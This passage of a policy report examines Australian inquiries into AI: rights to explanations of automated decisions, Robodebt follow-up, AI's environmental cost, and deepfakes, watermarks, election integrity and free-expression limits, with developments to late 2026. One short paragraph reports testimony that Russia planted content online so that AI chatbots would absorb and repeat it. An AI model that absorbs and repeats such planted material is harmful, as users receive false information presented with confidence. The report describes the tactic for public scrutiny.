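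In Recommendation 11, the committee asked the government to implement the proposals on automated decisions from a review of the Privacy Act. The most important was Proposal 19.3, a right to request meaningful information about how an organisation makes such decisions. Recommendation 12 was to implement recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the royal commission into Robodebt.

| Proposal | Decisions it would cover | What an affected person would get |
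|---|---|---|
| Proposal 19.3 (committee Recommendation 11) | Substantially automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, by government or business | Meaningful information, on request, about how the organisation makes the decisions |
| Robodebt 17.1 (committee Recommendation 12) | Automated decisions in government services | A plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review, with independent experts able to examine the rules and algorithms |
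| Robodebt 17.2 (committee Recommendation 12) | Automated decisions in government services | A body that monitors the systems, so that finding a fault does not depend on individual complaints |

How much Proposal 19.3 would help depends on what counts as meaningful information. The Law Council said that, besides being told that an organisation had used AI, people needed an intelligible explanation of the training data, how the system turns inputs into outputs, and what the organisation had done about bias. The Australian Information Industry Association objected to making companies open up large models in which they had invested tens of billions of dollars. That is a fair objection to publishing a whole model, but someone refused a loan mainly needs to know what the bank's system relied on.

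Being told about a decision also does not give a person the right to challenge it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain human intervention and contest the result when a significant decision about them is made only by automated processing. Neither of the committee's recommendations would give an Australian the same right against a private company. The committee relied on the mandatory guardrails for this, as one of them would have let people challenge the outcomes of high-risk AI. The government left the guardrails out of its response, so the refused borrower was left without that protection as well.

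### The law in late 2026

The Australian Government agreed to Proposal 19.3 in September 2023. In its April 2026 response, it retreated from that agreement, writing that it was "considering this proposal" as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. The response also left the position of private companies unclear, because the review had proposed a right against businesses as well as agencies.

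In its response to Recommendation 12, the government repeated that it accepted both of the royal commission's recommendations. This committed it to little, because the royal commission had asked it only to "consider" a legal framework and a monitoring body. The Attorney-General's Department was developing the framework, which would apply whether or not a system used AI, but the response did not describe a monitoring body or give a date for legislation. In 2024 the department had told the committee that it had not yet comprehensively audited automated decision-making across the Commonwealth. The framework was still under consideration when the government announced its AI safety priorities in July 2026, according to *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026).

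From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions for a decision to be covered. A computer program must make the decision or do something substantially and directly related to making it, the program must use personal information about an individual, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

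The duty can apply even to a spreadsheet with automated formulas, or to a ranking that strongly influences a manager's final choice. It therefore covers some situations where automation bias is likely. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), consulted on the harder cases in May. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) includes fictional examples of a business charging people different prices and of a job advertisement targeted in a discriminatory way.

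A borrower who is refused a loan could read in the bank's privacy policy that a program uses financial information to approve or reject applications, but not why it rejected theirs. The changes also do not give people a general right to ask for human review, as HopgoodGanim Lawyers point out.

The government's draft privacy bill of 31 August 2026 does not appear to fill this gap. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) lists a test of whether companies handle personal information fairly and reasonably, stronger consent, and a right to have large platforms erase data, but no right to information about automated decisions. *The Next Wave of Australian Privacy Reform*, a law firm summary by Fiddian, Klimt and colleagues (2026), does not list one either.

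The bill could still help indirectly. Fiddian and colleagues note that information an organisation generates with AI, such as an inference about a customer, would expressly count as information it had collected. People may then find it easier to access a score that a company holds about them, although the score alone would not explain how it was produced. The bill was only a draft for consultation, and Corrs' *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* warned that the government might change it or not proceed.

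Kate Chaney's private member's bill is much closer to Recommendation 12. According to a machine-written summary on the legislation-tracking website OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks before automating significant decisions and to give affected people meaningful explanations. Humans would need to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, audit them. This would provide the monitoring body that the government's response lacks, without creating a new agency. But a private member's bill has little chance of passing without government support, and this one would not help someone whose bank or employer made the decision.

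### The environment

The Commission also treated AI's environmental effects as a human rights issue, because the United Nations Human Rights Council recognised a right to a healthy environment in 2021 and the General Assembly did so in 2022. It proposed work with the private sector in Recommendation 6, and also saw a need for reporting on the environmental effects of updating and using models. It cited a 2019 estimate that training one large language model emits about 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, but the figure from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum was for an automated search through many possible model designs. Training a single model once produced far less. In Recommendation 13, which was broader and less specific about emissions, the committee called on the government to coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure so that it is sustainable and in the national interest. In April 2026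 the Australian Government replied that it was developing voluntary principles for data centre investment with the states and territories. The energy and water rules it promised in July would be firmer, but rules for data centres in Australia will not reduce emissions from models that companies train overseas or provide the reporting on models that the Commission wanted.

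## Deepfakes, disinformation and free expression

### The Commission's argument and examples

The Australian Human Rights Commission gave more of its May submission to false content than to any other subject. It argued that AI models can produce persuasive falsehoods cheaply and tailor them to their audience, and that people find these falsehoods increasingly hard to recognise. It cited Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had shown publicly in February 2024 but not yet released, as an example of the last problem.

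The Commission was worried about voters and public trust, but also about the people shown in the fakes. On voters and trust it gave three examples from overseas:

- In March 2022 a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, told Ukrainian troops to surrender. It spread on social media and appeared briefly on a Ukrainian news website. The case shows that a forger can get a fake onto an outlet people trust. But the troops did not surrender, and the video had nothing to do with voting.
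- The day before Pakistan's 2024 general election, an altered video of a candidate, Muhammad Basharat Raja, began circulating on Facebook. In it he appeared to tell people to boycott the election. A candidate has almost no time to correct a fake released that late. The Commission did not say how many people saw the video or whether any of them stayed at home.
- More than 100 deepfake video ads impersonated Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, on Meta's platforms in December 2023 and January 2024. Someone had paid Meta to promote them, so its checks on advertisers had failed. The ads were bait for an investment scam, which makes them better evidence about fraud than about elections.

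None of these examples shows that a deepfake changed anyone's vote, and the Commission claimed only that they highlighted "the potential" for harm. In its one example with a measured effect, the Dow Jones index fell 0.3 per cent in four minutes after a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon appeared.

The argument based on harm to the people depicted is stronger, because a sexual deepfake can hurt someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. The Commission cited an estimate by the company Sensity AI that 90 to 95 per cent of deepfake videos online are non-consensual pornography. Deakin Law School told the committee that deepfake harassment harms women in public life more than men. Such harassment can affect an election without deceiving any voters if it leads a woman not to run for office.

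### Watermarks

The Commission asked for watermarks but did not say whether the law should require them. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the main chapter of the committee's interim report, describes two kinds. A visible watermark is a label that anyone can see, while an invisible one is a signal that the AI model embeds in its output and that detection software can read.

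An invisible watermark helps someone scrolling through a news feed only if the platform checks for it and displays the result. A determined forger can also remove a watermark, add a false one, or use a model that doesn't produce them. A video without a watermark is therefore not necessarily real, and if people start to assume it is, unmarked fakes could become more convincing.

Another approach is to use credentials to verify where content came from. Adobe described a system in which creators attach a record to their work showing who made it, when and with what tools. The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology, an engineers' group, suggested asking legitimate creators to mark their content and gradually pressing platforms to exclude or demote content that fails verification.

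This could also help with what the Australian Broadcasting Corporation called the "liars dividend", the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. But a bystander who films something important on an ordinary phone may have no credentials to attach, so a platform that demotes unmarked content would also hide real evidence.

### Deepfakes as high-risk AI

The Commission particularly wanted deepfakes treated as high-risk AI when people use them in pornography or to influence democratic processes. It pointed out that the European Union had not classed them as high-risk. That was true of deepfakes as a category, but the committee noted that the EU's AI Act does classify as high-risk any AI system intended to influence an election or how people vote. Because this definition depends on what a system is intended for, it could cover a tool built to make fake campaign videos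 but probably not a general video generator that a campaigner misuses.

The EU has since gone further on pornography than the Australian Human Rights Commission asked. A ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet the safety duties, but they may not sell banned ones. The amendment to the AI Act that introduced the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's classification of election systems therefore has little practical effect so far.

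### Foreign interference and research

The Commission's recommendations 4 and 5, on disrupting interference campaigns and supporting independent research, repeated recommendations 11 and 13 of the Senate Select Committee on Foreign Interference through Social Media, which had reported in August 2023.

The Commission argued that foreign governments already use social media to skew public debate, and that AI will cheaply do work that groups such as Russia's "troll farms" have paid people to do. It also cited survey figures showing that young people increasingly get their news from social media.

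Recommendation 4 is cautious, since it calls only for an investigation and names no agency or new power. Recommendation 5 is more useful than it looks, because the Commission's three examples could not establish how common foreign synthetic content is or how it affects Australian democracy. The Commission admitted a "clear need" for research on both questions.

### The free-expression condition

The Commission said that "robust safeguards for freedom of expression must form part of any measures" against misinformation and disinformation. It warned that without them, there was a real risk that those measures would target differing opinions.

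Curbing disinformation can conflict with protecting free expression. Suppose a law fines platforms for leaving harmful falsehoods online but not for deleting true posts. A platform's safest policy would be to delete anything doubtful. This would remove some accurate posts along with the false ones, and would probably affect people with unpopular views the most. Someone also has to decide what is false, sometimes before there is enough evidence to be sure.

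A law about deepfakes avoids part of this problem, because a court can usually determine as a matter of fact whether a politician said the words in a video, without judging the politician's opinions. But satirists use the same technology, and such a law would not address written lies.

Finlay told the committee that "a careful balance must always be struck" between protecting people from AI-generated disinformation and protecting free expression. She said a good law should have precise definitions and enough accountability and transparency for citizens to see how the authorities were applying it. Any such law would have to respect the implied freedom of political communication, a limit that the High Court has found in Australia's Constitution. Courts can strike down a law that burdens political communication more than its purpose justifies.

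The government was already trying to pass a law of this kind. On 12 September 2024 it introduced a bill on misinformation and disinformation that would have placed new duties on digital platforms and given new powers to the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority. The Commission had commented on an earlier draft in its August 2023 submission, *Finding balance*, which it cited in May 2024 to support its free-expression condition. The Commission supported the aim of combating misinformation but thought the draft's definitions were too broad. Finlay's call for precision echoes that concern. The government dropped the bill in November 2024 because it lacked the Senate votes to pass it.

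### The interim report

The committee cited the Commission or Finlay four times in its chapter on democracy. It quoted the Commission's request for watermarks, listed Finlay in a footnote among the witnesses who supported them, and used her evidence on free expression twice. It did not cite the Commission on high-risk deepfakes or on foreign interference.

The committee was mostly concerned about a gap in electoral law. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, can act against campaign material that does not properly state who authorised it or is likely to mislead people about how to cast a vote. It cannot act against a deepfake that misrepresents a candidate's views if the material is properly authorised. Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, did not want that power. He saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if his staff had to rule on what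 was true.

Several witnesses pointed to South Korea, which bans deepfakes in election campaigning for 90 days before a vote. Its authorities found 388 violations before the April 2024 election. Santow told the committee that the Korean regulator also had the resources to enforce the law and worked closely with platforms to remove material quickly. The committee thought a similar ban was worth considering but was unsure how it would protect parody, whether it would survive a constitutional challenge, and who would enforce it if the AEC would not.

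With an election due by May 2025, the committee proposed voluntary codes first and possible legislation later. Information Age noted that the deadline for any legislation was the following election, due by 2028. The committee wrote that it was "unconvinced" that voluntary codes would ultimately work.

| Interim recommendation | Coalition senators, October 2024 | Government, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
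| 1. Voluntary codes on watermarks and credentials before the 2025 election | No objection in principle, final position reserved | Cited a December 2025 labelling guide for businesses |
| 2. Review of rules on electoral deepfakes, with any legislation before the following election | Welcomed a review, opposed a rushed law | Will consider changes after another committee's inquiry |
| 3. Make deepfake laws fit with the guardrails, the misinformation bill and truth-in-advertising laws | Strongly opposed | No direct answer |
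| 4. Apply the mandatory guardrails to AI in electoral settings | No objection in principle, final position reserved | No direct answer |
| 5. Improve AI literacy | Not opposed, but wanted the Opposition consulted | Cited an AEC campaign and a planned media literacy strategy |

Recommendation 4 is the closest to what the Commission wanted, but its scope is different. The Commission wanted deepfakes, including pornographic ones, on the high-risk list, while the committee wanted the guardrails to cover any AI system used in an electoral or political setting. That could include a voter-targeting tool that doesn't produce deepfakes.

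In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge objected that the committee had described a serious risk but failed to propose an urgent remedy. He wanted a temporary ban on deepfake videos of candidates from the formal start of the election until the day after the vote. The ban would have exempted parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, and would have expired when the new Parliament began.

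Shoebridge described the banned material as "unauthorised" videos. He presumably meant videos made without the candidate's permission, because his own example was a fake of the Prime Minister that carried a proper electoral authorisation. His exemptions answer much of the free-speech objection, although somebody would still have had to decide within days whether a video was satire.

The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, thought haste was the greater danger and warned that a rushed law restricting speech could mean that "the cure will be worse than the disease". They called the misinformation bill "dystopian" and argued that no government body should decide what is true, since civil society can challenge false statements. This overlaps with the Commission's free-expression condition, but the Commission saw a clear need to combat false information and wanted safeguards inside the measures,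 while McGrath and Reynolds rejected the main measures. Their argument is stronger against laws on truth in general than against a narrow ban on faking a candidate's words, because voters cannot weigh competing ideas if they don't know who expressed them.

### The American election

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence concluded in *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of its final report, that AI "appears not to have had a significant impact" on the course or result of the November 2024 United States election. It noted relatively few reports of deepfakes or other AI-generated political disinformation.

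There was still plenty of disinformation, some of it from Russia. The committee mentioned fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats against polling places, neither of which involved AI. It reaffirmed its five interim recommendations and added that social media platforms should be accountable for what they publish.

The committee reported three weeks after the vote and cited no study of voters, so this is only a first impression. It still weakens Shoebridge's case for urgency. It also raises a problem for the committee's own plan, because watermarks on AI content would not have exposed videos that people staged or edited by hand. The Commission's Recommendation 4 holds up better, since it was partly about foreign interference campaigns, whatever tools they use.

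### Australia's 2025 election

The committee had thought it a "near certainty" that people would try to spread AI-generated disinformation at the next Australian election. In April 2026, the Australian Government reported its Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's finding that AI had not interfered with the running of the 2025 election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. This does not contradict the committee's prediction, which was about attempts rather than their effects. The finding also does not establish whether a deepfake changed anyone's opinion of a candidate.

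A witness named Devon Whittle described another method to a parliamentary inquiry into the election. He said Russia had placed content about Australia across the internet so that AI models would absorb it and repeat it to users, the news agency AAP reported. This did not seem to have had a direct effect, but he thought it could become a problem. A watermark would not help, because a chatbot's answer could be correctly labelled as AI-generated and still be false.

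In its reply to the interim report, the government also pointed to a 2024 electoral bill that would have prohibited inaccurate and misleading electoral communications and required a statement on any material altered with AI or other digital technology. The government did not mention that the bill never became law. Labor had put its truth-in-advertising plans on hold before the election to focus on political donations and spending, according to AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned*.

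The labelling guide the government cited came out seven months after the election and advised businesses, not campaigns. On new electoral laws, the government deferred to the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, which reviews each federal election. The committee made 14 recommendations in July 2026 but left generative AI for a final report due in November, as The Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026) reported.

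### Deepfake law in late 2026

Federal law still has no general ban on political deepfakes. According to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026), Jeff Pope, Rogers's successor, told the new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2026 that the AEC could act against a deepfake of a senior politician telling people to fill in their ballots incorrectly. He said it could do nothing about one that showed the Prime Minister handing a bag of cash to "someone dodgy". Pope raised the possibility of a legal duty to label deepfakes, but warned that banning them entirely might breach the implied freedom of political communication.

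South Australia went further before its March 2026 state election, banning electoral ads that use deepfakes to show a person doing something they did not do, unless that person consents. Region (2025) reported penalties of up to A$5,000 and a requirement to label political ads that use AI. Because the ban depends on consent, officials do not have to judge whether a political claim is true, which addresses much of the concern that Rogers and the Coalition senators raised. The penalty may be too small to deter a major party.

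Australian political parties have become prominent users of deepfakes. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports truth-in-advertising laws, collected examples in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). In Victoria's 2026 campaign, the Liberals ran deepfake ads based on rumours that the Labor premier napped at work, and Labor published a Halloween-themed ad showing two rival leaders threatening to "Americanise" the health system. The Commission's recommendations on foreign interference do not cover ads like these. A label might add little, since many viewers would already recognise a Halloween ad as fake.

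The law on sexual deepfakes is firmer. In August 2024 Parliament amended the Criminal Code to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images created or altered with AI. The government has also promised to restrict access to "nudify" tools through app stores and search engines, whereas the EU has banned the tools.

On 28 October 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms. The bill then went to the Senate, where the Coalition has said it will vote against it, according to *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report on the website Bot Mutiny.

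In November the Joint Select Committee recognised that people need more control over how others use their image, voice and likeness in AI-generated content, according to an industry reaction in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. A law along those lines could protect political candidates and victims of deepfake pornography in the same way, by requiring the consent of the person depicted. It would still need an exception for satire, because few politicians would consent to it.
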